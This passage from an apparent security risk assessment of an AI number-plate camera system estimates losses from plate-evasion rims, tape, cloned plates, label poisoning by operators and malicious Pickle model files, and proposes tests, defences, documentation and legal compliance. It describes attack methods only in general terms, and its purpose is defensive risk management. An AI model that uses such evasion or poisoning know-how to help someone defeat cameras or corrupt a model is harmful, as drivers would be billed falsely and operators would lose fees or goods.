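The number of evasion attempts is the least certain of these figures. *New AI ANPR camera tech exposes UK 'ghost' number plate epidemic* (Jervis, September 2026) reported that as many as one in 15 cars are thought to have plates that dodge cameras. If each of those cars counted as an attempt, the company would face 1.17 million attempts a year and lose €1.75 million. It would already have noticed, because about 1,600 stays a day would be going wrong. Some drivers probably fit such plates to avoid other cameras and still pay for parking. The company can check how common the plates are by looking at a random sample of 1,500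 stored photographs. If one car in 15 had such a plate, about 100 photographs would show a suspicious one.

The closest published test of fooling the camera is by Kalidasu and Ganapathy, who put a printed rim around the plate of a real car. The rim reduced the number of correct readings by 49% overall and by 60% in full sun. A second rim, meant to make the plate read as another that differed by two characters, succeeded in 14% of pictures. The attack cost less than $100, and AI coding assistants wrote all the software. However, the researchers had the plate reader's model files, and the driver in this assessment does not, so the estimate of 0.5 is probably too high for a calculated rim, though it may be too low for a strip of tape over a digit.

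The 0.2 chance that reviewers miss a misread plate could easily be too low, because they never see plates that the software misreads with high confidence. In Kalidasu and Ganapathy's digital tests, the software misread 47% of the plates it found when the disruptive rim was present. If reviewers caught none of the 438 attempts that fooled the camera, the yearly loss would rise to €6,570.

The estimated chance of attempted poisoning is only 0.02 a year, even with operators at 120 sites, because an operator who wants to help a friend can cancel the charge, which is much easier than corrupting a model. If each site has two operators, the estimate implies a 1 in 12,000 chance that any one of them tries in a given year. The €150,000 loss might consist of €30,000 for site visits, €20,000 in refunds and €100,000 in lost contracts.

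### The first ranking

Multiplying attempts, chance of success and loss gives the expected yearly loss for each threat.

| Threat | Calculation | Expected yearly loss | Loss from one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen administrator password | 0.05 × €200,000 | €10,000 | €200,000 |
| Malicious code in a model file | 0.01 × €300,000 | €3,000 | €300,000 |
| Evasion | 876 × 0.5 × 0.2 × €15 | €1,314 | €15 |
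| Poisoning through corrections | 0.02 × 0.2 × €150,000 | €600 | €150,000 |

The two attacks on the model account for 13% of the total of €14,914. The stolen password alone accounts for 67%.

The last column matters as much as the yearly figure. Evasion costs a little more than €100 a month, which the company can treat as a routine expense. Any of the other three could put a firm with €100,000 in the bank out of business. If those three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 6% in one year and 28% over five years.

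The €15 figure leaves out the harm to a driver billed for somebody else's stay. If 14% of the 876 attempts made the camera read another person's plate, about 120 people a year could get a false bill. This is close to a worst case, because most evaders have no reason to impersonate a particular car, and many false readings would match no registered vehicle.

### Changing the inputs by a factor of ten

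Some of these inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten. The table shows where each threat would rank if one of its inputs changed and the other three threats kept their original estimates.

| Threat | Ten times lower | First estimate | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | €1,000 (3rd) | €10,000 (1st) | €100,000 (1st) |
| Malicious code | €300 (4th) | €3,000 (2nd) | €30,000 (1st) |
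| Evasion | €131 (4th) | €1,314 (3rd) | €13,140 (1st) |
| Poisoning | €60 (4th) | €600 (4th) | €6,000 (2nd) |

Probabilities can rise less because they cannot exceed 100%. The chance of fooling the camera can at most double, which would leave evasion in third place at €2,628. The share of cases that reviewers miss can rise fivefold, which would move evasion up to second. Evasion would reach first place only if attempts rose to about one in 2,600 stays, or if several inputs were all too low.

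Only one of the six pairs of threats keeps the same order no matter which single input changes. The stolen password always costs more than poisoning, because the initial estimates for the two differ by a factor of almost 17.

The company can also estimate how likely this ranking is to be right. Suppose it is 90% confident that each of the four totals is correct to within a factor of ten, and that the errors are independent and lognormally distributed. The chance that the stolen password costs more than poisoning is then 92%, but the chance that it costs more than malicious code is only 73%. The chance that malicious code costs more than evasion is 66%. The company can therefore be fairly confident about protecting passwords before it addresses poisoning, but it should not spend long debating whether malicious code or evasion ranks second.

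### The same camera at a warehouse gate

Now suppose that a customer connects the same camera to a warehouse gate, which opens when the software reads the plate of an approved delivery van. A thief copies such a plate, drives in and loads up. With two attempts a year, a 0.5 chance of success and €50,000 of stolen goods each time, the expected loss is:

$$2\times 0.5\times €50{,}000=€50{,}000\text{ a year}$$

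This one gate has 38 times the expected evasion loss of all 120 car parks, although the model is the same. If one input were ten times lower, the expected loss would still be €5,000, more than that from any car-park threat except the stolen password. An average of one successful theft a year means a 63% chance of at least one in any given year.

The camera works correctly in this attack, and a more accurate plate reader would make the theft more reliable. Training the model to resist adversarial patterns would not help stop it. A thief would also have little reason to use a printed rim, which impersonated a plate only 14% of the time even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

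Police and insurers' theft records would be the best evidence for the number of attempts. Cedar News' *Cloned number plate victims in England and Wales* (2026) reports that victims of copied plates will get a new reporting tool. The tool's data might eventually show how common copied plates are, though not how many thieves use them at warehouse gates.

The gate needs a second check that does not depend on the plate, such as a code for each booked delivery. If this reduced an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.05, it would reduce the expected loss by €45,000 a year. The customer, not the camera company, would probably suffer the theft, so the contract should state who is responsible for the second check. The company should also ask customers to tell it before they use plate readings for a new purpose.

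### Trials of the whole product

The cheapest useful test is to drive a car past one of the company's own cameras and check whether the resulting bill is correct. The bill is the result to record, because a misreading costs almost nothing if the rules or a reviewer later correct it.

Testers should start with an unaltered plate, then try simple tricks such as mud, tape over one digit, a bicycle rack and an odd plate angle. Next they can buy a ready-made pattern, and only then calculate a rim against the public detector. If tape works half the time, the company has a problem that a rim-resistant model would not solve. The tests should take place on private land with the site owner's permission.

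Some passes with an unaltered plate will also fail, so the company has to subtract that failure rate from the rate with tape. Yuan and Zhang call the difference the attack gain. For example, if the bill is wrong in 4 of 60 ordinary passes and 34 of 60 passes with tape, the attack gain is 50 percentage points. If the passes are independent, the 95% range is about 36 to 64 points.

Lighting needs its own tests, because a company that tested only at night with a flash would underestimate the daytime risk. Kalidasu and Ganapathy's rim failed when they photographed the plate at night with a flash, because the plate reflected the light strongly and the printed rim did not. The disruptive rim raised the number of correct readings by 35%, probably because it helped the software find the plate. The researchers expect a rim printed on reflective material to avoid the reflection problem.

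### Sixty passes without a success

Suppose that a calculated rim never works in 60 passes. The true success rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate *p* at which 60 failures in a row would happen only one time in 20:

$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 0.049$$

The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%. If that limit applied to all 876 attempts, evasion would cost at most about €131 a year instead of €1,314.

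The calculation requires independent trials, but repeated passes with one pattern are not independent. If the pattern doesn't suit the camera, it will probably fail every time, and the sixtieth failure will add little to what the first one showed. The car tests described earlier had this problem, since every pattern either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. Yuan and Zhang took about 2,100 photographs, but of only seven printed patches.

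In the extreme case, every pass with the same pattern has the same result, so only the number of patterns counts:

| How the company spends 60 passes | Independent results | 95% upper limit on the share of patterns that work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 patterns, one pass each | 60 | 5% |
| 12 patterns, five passes each | 12 | 22% |
| 6 patterns, ten passes each | 6 | 39% |
| 1 pattern, 60 passes | 1 | 95% |

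Real trials fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Statisticians use a correlation ρ, which is 0 if passes with the same pattern are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With *N* passes in total and *m* passes per pattern, the effective number of independent trials is roughly:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With six patterns, ten passes each and ρ = 0.5, the 60 passes provide about as much information as 11 independent passes, and the upper limit is 24%. Money is therefore better spent on printing more patterns than on driving past the camera more often with the same pattern.

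However many tests the camera passes, the company can't rule out a better attack, because the upper limit applies to patterns like those it tested and an attacker can look for a different kind. When Yuan and Zhang calculated a patch without simulating changes of view, it almost never worked after the camera moved. Simulating large changes made the patch work over a much wider range of distances and angles. A tester who left out that step might record 60 failed attacks on a camera that a more careful attacker could fool.

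### An exercise with planted labels

The company can test its defences against poisoning in a similar way. Each month, a manager copies the batch of corrections and adds 50 false ones to the copy, all from one site. The engineer who normally reviews the batch reviews the copy instead, without knowing which corrections are false. The company then trains a test model on the corrections that pass, checks whether it misreads the chosen plates, and deletes the test model. The manager removes the planted corrections before the company trains the real model.

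This measures the second poisoning input, the chance that an attempt works. Suppose that after ten months, three of the ten attempts passed the review and changed the model. The estimate would be 0.3, with a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.65, and the expected loss would be €900 a year, with a range of about €200 to €1,960. Even at the top of that range, poisoning would still cost less than the first estimate for malicious code. The planted labels should vary from month to month, because the company would learn about only one trick if it repeated the same one ten times.

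The exercise does not measure how often operators would try this, though they may try it less often if they know the company runs the exercise.

### Checks on a downloaded model

The check on model files should begin with their format, because Pickle files, which can run code when opened, remain common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular model collections published on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 9.3% of them, including collections from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Safetensors files avoid this problem because they store only data.

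If a model is available only as a Pickle file, the company can scan it before loading it, but scanners make mistakes. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25%), and an engineer who sees that many false alarms may start ignoring the warnings. ModelScan raised far fewer false alarms but missed every example of one new attack.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner that traces what a file would do without running the dangerous parts. It caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. If the 92 samples were independent, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 3%, but many of them reuse known methods, so the scanner might do worse against a new one.

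Another option is a restricted loader, which blocks anything not on an approved list. One such loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 from the YOLO family of object detectors. That is a serious drawback for a company whose plate detector may be a YOLO model. A small company can avoid most of this trouble by opening the file once on an isolated machine, converting it to Safetensors and keeping a hash of the converted file. This takes less than a day.

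None of these checks can detect a backdoor in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. To look for one, the company has to test the model's outputs.

### Comparing the protections

The costs and savings below are illustrative, like the other inputs.

| Protection | Yearly cost | Yearly saving | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second login step for administrators | €1,000 | €9,000 | Staff occasionally lock themselves out |
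| Verified model sources | €300 | €2,700 | Some useful models become harder to load |
| Reviewed retraining with a protected test set | €2,400 | €450, plus savings from honest mistakes | Updates reach the sites later |
| Human check before every charge | €1,950 | Few lost fees, but fewer false bills | Charges go out later |
| Query limits on an online demo | €200 | None unless the company has a demo | Some honest users hit the limit |
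| Adversarial training | €8,000 | €657 | Accuracy may fall, especially on rare plates |
| Accepting evasion | €0 | €0 | The loss may grow unnoticed |

The savings are based on the assumption that the second login step and the verified sources each stop nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise succeed. They are also based on reviewed retraining cutting the chance of successful poisoning from 0.2 to 0.05, and adversarial training halving the number of attempts that fool the camera.

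### Human review

Checking a photograph takes about ten seconds, which costs 5.6 cents at €20 an hour. Each evasion caught recovers €15, so checking pays for itself if at least one photograph in 270 shows an evasion that would otherwise succeed. Only one stay in 200,000 involves such an evasion. Reviewing every stay would cost about €970,000 a year to save €1,314.

Having a person check each charge before it goes out is much more sensible. If one stay in 500 leads to a charge, this takes 97 hours a year. If reviewers caught four out of five false bills, strangers would receive about 24 instead of 120. The check would not recover fees from drivers who park free, because they receive no charge.

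The UK government's 2022 *Private Parking Code of Practice* would have required a manual quality check of number-plate camera images before a parking charge was issued, but the government withdrew the code before it took full effect. Its rules on typing errors also suggested comparing the photograph with the make, model and colour on the vehicle's official record. That comparison would catch many impersonated plates, though not a copied plate on a matching car. The government laid a new draft, the *Private Parking Code of Practice* (2026), before Parliament on 20 October 2026, and it cannot come into force before late December.

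### Query limits and monitoring

Limiting each account on an online demo to 100 queries a day would considerably slow an attacker who learns from the model's answers. The company could also leave out the confidence score. Neither measure affects a driver at the entrance.

Monitoring for suspicious queries is harder. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a series of ordinary CCTV stills can look like an attack because the pictures are so similar. A commuter's car in the same lane every morning would cause the same problem. Their detector therefore also checks whether the model's confidence scores change as they would during a deliberate search. It caught all the attacks in their main tests, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier method.

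Attackers adapt to such detectors. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), the detector Blacklight caught 95 to 100% of older attacks but never caught the new one. Someone with several accounts can also get around a per-account limit. For a small company, the simplest protection is not to offer a public demo.

### Reviewed retraining and a protected test set

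A protected test set is a collection of photographs whose labels operators cannot change. The company has to test every new model on these photographs before sending it to the sites. With 2,000 photographs, a model with a true accuracy of 98% will usually score between 97.4% and 98.6%, so a fall of two percentage points would be noticeable. This test will usually not reveal a backdoor, so the company also needs somebody to review the corrections and compare the old and new models' answers.

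Automatic cleaning is an alternative, but it can fail against very simple triggers. *ODPure* (2026) describes a method that adds noise to pictures and then reconstructs them to remove triggers. In one test with a YOLO detector, the attack still succeeded 62% of the time after cleaning when the trigger was a plain white patch, which is about the easiest trigger for a driver to stick on a car.

Another automatic method removes unusual examples from the training data. Duddu and colleagues found in their survey that this makes poisoning less effective but lowers accuracy and can discard examples from minorities. In a car park, the unusual examples would include foreign and old-style plates, which the model probably most needs to learn from. A person should look at unusual corrections before the company deletes them.

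Four hours of review a month costs €2,400 a year and saves only €450 a year by preventing poisoning, so it is worth the money only if it also catches enough honest mistakes. If a bad update made by mistake would otherwise cost €50,000 once in ten years, and the review catches half of such updates, it saves another €2,500 a year and just pays for itself.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly in some experiments. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, trained the detector YOLOv10 on pictures of people with adversarial patches. Its score on ordinary pictures fell from 0.59 to 0.58. The trained detectors resisted the original patches better, but the researchers could then calculate new patches that worked against them. Training only on the newest patches made the detectors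 worse at resisting some of the older ones. Keeping all the old patches in the training data solved that problem, but the researchers still concluded that adversarial training alone is not enough.

The company would be retraining its model every time somebody designed a better pattern. Duddu and colleagues write that adversarial training can also make it easier to find out whether a particular picture was in the training data, and that it protects rare classes less well than common ones. In Yamaguchi's experiment, described earlier, adversarial training even helped one kind of query attack.

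Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) improves a method that hides different parts of a picture in turn and compares the model's answers. For patches covering 2.4% of the picture, the improved method guaranteed the right answer on 54 to 60% of test images, whatever the patch's pattern. It reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points and needed 666 runs of the model for each picture. The car-park company has two photographs for each stay, so it would have to run its model 64 million times a day.

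Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest cheaper measures, such as compressing and then sharpening each picture, or limiting unusually strong signals inside the model. The company could try compression and sharpening on the photographs from its own trials before considering €8,000 of adversarial training.

### Accepting or treating each risk

On these figures, the company should treat three of the risks and accept the fourth.

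| Threat | Loss before | Decision | Residual yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | €10,000 | Add a second login step | €1,000 |
| Malicious code | €3,000 | Verify and convert model files | €300 |
| Evasion | €1,314 | Accept | €1,314 |
| Poisoning | €600 | Review retraining, protect a test set | €150 |
| Total | €14,914 | | €2,764 |

The three treatments cost €3,700 a year and reduce the expected loss by €12,150. They also cut the chance of at least one very large loss in a year from about 6% to 0.7%, which may matter more to a company with little cash. Evasion is the largest remaining item, but that alone doesn't justify spending more on it.

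These decisions depend less on the exact estimates than the ranking does. If the password risk were ten times lower, the second login step would save €900 and cost €1,000, so buying it would be only a small mistake. If evasion were ten times more expensive, adversarial training would save €6,570 and still cost €8,000. Reviewed retraining is the closest decision. It would clearly be worth buying if poisoning were ten times more likely, but hard to justify if honest mistakes were rare. Better evidence would help most with this decision, and the planted-label exercise and a record of past bad updates would provide some.

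The company can accept the risk of losing its own parking fees, but it has no right to accept the risk of strangers being billed wrongly, so it should also pay the €1,950 for a human check before every charge. At the warehouse gate, the owner of the goods has to help decide what risk is acceptable.

If the company accepts the risk of evasion, it should also set a figure that would make it reconsider. At the illustrative rates, reviewers would catch about 350 evasions a year, or 29 a month. If they caught 290 a month and still missed a fifth of attempts, evasion would cost about €13,000 a year. If they caught almost none, either few drivers would be trying or the reviewers would be missing most attempts. The company could find out which by staging a few attempts.

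## Documents for managers, customers and regulators

The company has decided to treat three risks, accept a fourth and pay for a human check before every charge. Managers, customers and regulators now have to act on those decisions, and they need different documents because they have different choices to make.

| Reader | Decision | Document | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Which protections to buy and which risks to accept | One-page summary | Costs, savings, worst single loss, recommendation |
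| Staff | What to do next and who does it | Risk register | Scenario, evidence, owner, deadline, warning signs |
| Customers | Whether to buy, and which checks to add on site | Security statement | What the company tested, on which version, and what it left out |
| Insurers | Whether to cover the company, and at what price | Security statement with loss estimates | Loss ranges, protections in place, past incidents |
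| Regulators | Whether the product meets the law | Technical file | Design, data, risk assessment, test records |

Staff should update the register first and copy its figures into the other documents. Otherwise the company may give its insurer and a customer different figures.

The one-page summary would contain two requests for the managing director, to approve €5,650 a year for four protections and to accept about €1,300 a year in lost parking fees. It would include a warning that each of the three treated risks could still cost more than the company has in the bank. It should list the least certain number behind each request, because a manager may prefer to pay for a test of that number before deciding.

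### A register entry for poisoning

This is a full risk-register entry for poisoning through operators' corrections, written before the company has tested its own review process:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | R4, 7 December 2026 |
| Scenario | A site operator, or somebody with a stolen operator login, adds false corrections to a monthly batch. The next model misreads chosen plates, for example by reading a friend's car as exempt. |
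| People harmed | The company, car-park owners, and drivers who receive false bills |
| Evidence | The access list shows 240 operator logins. The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues contains one anonymous report of sabotage by labellers. In laboratory experiments, small numbers of false labels caused chosen errors. |
| Rating | Likelihood Low, impact High, overall Low |
| Estimate | €600 a year; €150,000 for one success |
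| Range | €60 to €6,000 a year |
| Confidence | Low, because nobody has measured how often operators try this |
| Owner | Lead engineer |
| Treatment | By 1 March 2027, a second person reviews every batch, and an engineer compares the old and new models on a protected test set |
| Residual risk | About €150 a year (range €15 to €1,500); one success would still cost €150,000 |
| Accepted by | Managing director |
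| Review date | 7 June 2027 |
| Events that force an earlier review | A stolen operator login; a cluster of changed readings from one site; one customer supplying over a quarter of corrections; automatic retraining; a new use for the readings; two of the first ten planted batches getting past the review |

NIST's table gives a Low risk rating for a High impact and a Low likelihood, even with a loss of €150,000. The company treats the risk anyway because its savings could not cover one successful attack. The earlier illustration of the table gave the same threat a Moderate rating because it used a very high probability that an attempt would do harm, whereas the estimate here is one in five.

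The event involving planted batches has a set threshold, at least two misses out of ten, so that nobody has to argue later about what counts as a bad result. The chance of reaching it is 9% if the review's miss rate is 5%, as the company hopes, and 85% if the rate is 30%. So the rule will occasionally cause an unnecessary review, but it will usually expose a review process that doesn't work.

Someone other than the risk's owner should also check the treatment. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It concerns companies that build powerful general-purpose models, but the division also works in a firm of 25. The managing director oversees the risk, the lead engineer owns it, and the person who runs retraining monitors it. Someone who did not build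 the model, perhaps an outside tester once a year, provides assurance.

### An assurance case

A register entry records a judgment about a risk, while an assurance case gives the reasons to believe a claim about the product. It consists of the claim, an argument that divides the claim into smaller steps, and evidence for each step. A good assurance case also lists what could prove each step wrong.

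Suppose the company claims, "In daylight at a standard entrance, fewer than 5% of the rims a driver could calculate from a public plate reader cause a wrong bill."

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered the whole product | Testers recorded the final bill for each pass | A reviewer recognised the test car |
| The tested rims resemble those a driver would make | 60 rims, calculated against three public readers | A driver uses a method that the testers did not try |
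| The testers made enough passes | No wrong bills in 60 passes with 60 rims, which gives a 95% upper limit of 4.9% | The rims were close copies of each other |
| Customers have the version that the company tested | The model file on the server has the same hash as the tested file | The next monthly update |

The claim depends on all four steps. If the company is 90% sure of each step and errors in the steps are independent, it can be only about 66% sure that all four hold (0.9⁴). Anyone who doubts the claim can point to the step they disagree with, which is harder with a folder of test reports.

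The company retrains its model every month, but the full test result applies only to the version tested. Repeating all 60 passes each month would be expensive, so the company could test each update with the ten rims that came closest to fooling the model. It should put the test date on the full result and repeat the whole test after any large change to the model.

### Model cards, dataset records and component lists

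A model card briefly describes a model's purpose, version, accuracy and known limits. Bieringer and colleagues point out that model cards and similar templates often contain little about security beyond the protections in place, if they mention it at all. The car-park company can add a few lines on which attacks it tried, what the attacker knew, how many patterns were used and which version was tested. The card should also give separate accuracy figures for night-time photographs and foreign plates, because a single average can hide a weakness in either.

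A dataset record describes where training data came from and what happened to it. For each monthly batch, the company could record the number of corrections from each site, the logins that submitted them, the reviewer's name and the number rejected. If somebody notices a poisoned model months later, an engineer can use this record to trace the suspicious corrections. Number plates are often personal data, so the company should not keep every photograph indefinitely. It could keep the login, the date and both readings for longer than the photographs.

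A component list, or bill of materials, names every part the company did not write. For the downloaded detector, it would give the publisher, version, file format, download date and hash. If researchers later announce that someone has corrupted the detector, the company can check in minutes whether it uses the affected file. Like a hash check, the list cannot reveal a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

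The lists can use the same identifiers as the register. Bieringer and colleagues recommend separate records for vulnerabilities and incidents, because an incident can involve several weaknesses, each of which can also lead to other incidents.

### Wording the uncertainty

A salesperson might want to write: "Our cameras are secure against adversarial attacks." No test could support that sentence, because it covers every attacker, pattern and future version. The evidence in the assurance case would support something like this:

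> In November 2026, we tested version 4.2 with 60 different printed rims, each on one daytime pass through a standard entrance. None caused a wrong bill. If those rims are typical, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 5%. We did not test at night, with reflective ink, or against someone who has our model files. The result applies only to version 4.2.

The longer statement is less impressive but more useful, because a customer whose car park is busiest at night can see that the result doesn't cover night-time conditions and ask for another test.

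"No known attacks" means little if the company has no way of noticing attacks, so the company should also report how many staged attempts its staff detected. Words such as "unlikely" need numbers beside them. UK intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for a chance of roughly 25 to 35%, while a car-park manager might take it to mean one in a hundred.

Careless wording can also have legal consequences. A company's duties under the EU AI Act depend largely on its product's intended purpose, and Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) notes that regulators look for that purpose in instructions, promotional material and sales statements. If the company writes in a brochure that its plate camera "prevents collisions at the entrance", it has advertised a safety function that it never designed or tested.

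### Deciding what to disclose

Details that reassure customers can also help attackers. For example, the poisoning experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that publishing the name of the plate detector could remove a real obstacle to poisoning it.

The argument for openness is that secrets leak and buyers need information. For instance, Wang and colleagues did not name the cars they tested, so the owners could not find out whether the results applied to their cars.

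The company could reasonably publish its results and limits while withholding anything an attacker could use directly. It would publish the number of rims it tested, the conditions and the success rate, but withhold working patterns, model files, the confidence threshold and the rule for choosing which corrections get a second look. A large customer could see the component list under a confidentiality agreement. In the register, the company should estimate the risk both with the detector's name secret and with it known, so that a leak does not invalidate the whole assessment.

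If a test finds a rim that works, the company should tell customers that such rims exist and what they can do about them, such as switching on a loop sensor under the entrance lane, but customers don't need the design. The company should also publish a contact address for outside researchers and agree with them on a publication date. Delay is easier to justify when a fix is on its way. A weakness with no fix may stay open for years, and keeping it secret would leave customers unable to protect themselves.

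### Law: the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU even if they are based elsewhere, according to the text of Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). Its most demanding rules apply only to "high-risk" systems:

- Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the product's life.
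- Article 11 requires technical documentation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 11* explains that the provider has to prepare it before launch and keep it up to date.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

Article 9 concerns harm to people, so a table of the company's own expected losses would not satisfy it. The estimated number of drivers who receive false bills would be more relevant.

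None of these three duties applies yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Guides written before the amendment may still give August 2026 as the start date.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help to sort vision products:

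| Product | Probable status | High-risk rules begin |
|---|---|---|
| Plate reader for parking charges | Not high-risk | Not applicable |
| Shop camera that recognises products going into a basket | Not high-risk | Not applicable |
| Camera that identifies people by face from a distance | High-risk, where the law allows it at all | 2 December 2027 |
| System that adjusts traffic lights for a road operator officially designated as critical | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
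| Scan-reading software that is a medical device and needs an outside safety assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Person detector that triggers a forklift's emergency brake | Similar requirements to come under machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

The Commission states in its draft that number-plate readers used to look for particular vehicles do not use biometric data or profile people. Its example concerns police work, but the Commission also describes the Annex III list as exhaustive, and charging for private parking is not on it. A provider whose product is on the list can claim an exemption if the product poses no significant risk, but must record its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. The car-park company probably has no such duty, though a half-page note explaining its classification would still be worth writing.

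The classification could change when the Commission adopts its final guidelines, which it planned to do by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a seller of compliance software. A customer might also make the camera part of a high-risk system. The July amendment would then make that customer the provider, but the original company would have to supply documentation and technical help unless it had clearly ruled out such a change, and the security statement is a good place to do so.

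The amendment reduces the paperwork for small firms that make high-risk products. They may use a simplified documentation form, which the Commission must produce and outside assessors must accept. Their quality-management system can be proportionate to their size, although the required level of protection stays the same. A high-risk product that meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

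Suppliers of components for high-risk systems normally have to agree in writing to provide the information the provider needs, but the amendment exempts most free, open-source components. A company that downloads a free detector would have to get its evidence by testing. Companies also have no harmonised standard for robustness or cybersecurity. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and that it covers quality management.

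High-risk products already on sale when the rules take effect are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear when retraining would count as such a change. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which reposts the Commission's plans, lists future guidance on the closely related question of substantial modification.

The car-park company must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, because this duty applies to companies that provide or use AI systems, whatever the system's classification. A short training session on poisoning for the people who review corrections would help to meet this duty and would probably improve the reviews.

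Trade unionists have criticised the amendment for going too far. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They object that workers have to wait until 2028 for safeguards under machinery law. A company that sells this kind of AI could keep such records now, since an injured worker would need them even if the law did not yet require them.

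### Law: the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is more urgent for the example company. It covers "products with digital elements", which McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes as a broad category of hardware and software that connects to another device or network. A networked plate camera sold in the EU fits that description. The company's server probably counts as part of the product, because the camera cannot work without it.

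Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification after the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. The early warning may be due on a weekend, so the company should name two people who can send the report, in case one is away. The Act exempts small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not the 72-hour one.

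The duty also covers cameras that the company sold years ago and no longer supports. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, so the company need not search its old products for flaws.

The Act fits some of the company's threats better than others:

| Event | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| Malicious code from a model file runs in the product | Yes, as a severe incident |
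| An intruder uses a known software flaw to enter the server | Probably, as an actively exploited vulnerability |
| False corrections corrupt the deployed model | Arguably, if they damage an important function |
| A driver avoids a fee with a printed rim | Unclear |
| A driver fits a copied plate that the camera reads correctly | Probably not, because the product has no flaw |

The first row follows TechTarget's explanation that severe incidents include introducing or running malicious code in a product. For the unclear cases, Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering a voluntary report. Whatever the company decides, it should write down its reasons the same day.

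Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, 2026). They include a documented cybersecurity risk assessment, technical documentation, a machine-readable list of software components and a policy for handling reports from outside researchers. Manufacturers will also have to publish information about flaws they have fixed, but if early publication would be dangerous, they can wait until users have had a chance to install the update. The company's register and component list would supply much of this material. The Commission's non-binding guidance from July 2026 covers risk assessments, among other subjects, and includes 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts, according to TechInformed.

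### Voluntary guidance

The following documents create no legal duties on their own, although a customer can make one compulsory by writing it into a contract.

| Document | What it offers | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) | 13 principles, including assessing threats, securing suppliers, documenting data and models, testing and monitoring | Deciding how much testing is enough |
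| ETSI EN 304 223 | A European standard based on the UK code | The same decision |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Definitions of attacks and a survey of defences | Estimating likelihood and cost |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Four functions: govern, map, measure and manage | Choosing a way to score risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI across an organisation, with optional certification | Showing that a particular model resists attack |

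The UK code is the best starting point for a firm of 25 because it is short and deals specifically with AI security. The ETSI standard gives much the same advice in a form that a European customer can cite in a contract. It isn't one of the AI Act's harmonised standards, so following it doesn't create a presumption that a high-risk product complies with the Act.

NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, is useful here mainly for making sure that the company, its testers and its customers mean the same thing by "evasion" or "backdoor". NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is broader. Its "map" function corresponds roughly to the scenario in a register entry, "measure" to the evidence and estimate, "manage" to the treatment, and "govern" to the owner and reviews. Muhammad and colleagues fairly criticise the framework for providing no method of scoring risks, but a company can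 use expected yearly loss for that.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an assessor found a working management system, but not that anyone tested the product against attacks, for example by driving a car with a printed rim past the camera. A small company should probably pay for certification only if customers ask for it, and otherwise spend the money on tests.

### Whether the documents change decisions

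There is little direct evidence that security documents change what companies do. The closest studies concern other kinds of AI documentation. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it. The eleven who also received a datasheet describing the data mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the rest. This suggests that a good record can help engineers notice a problem, but the study was small and did not involve attacks.

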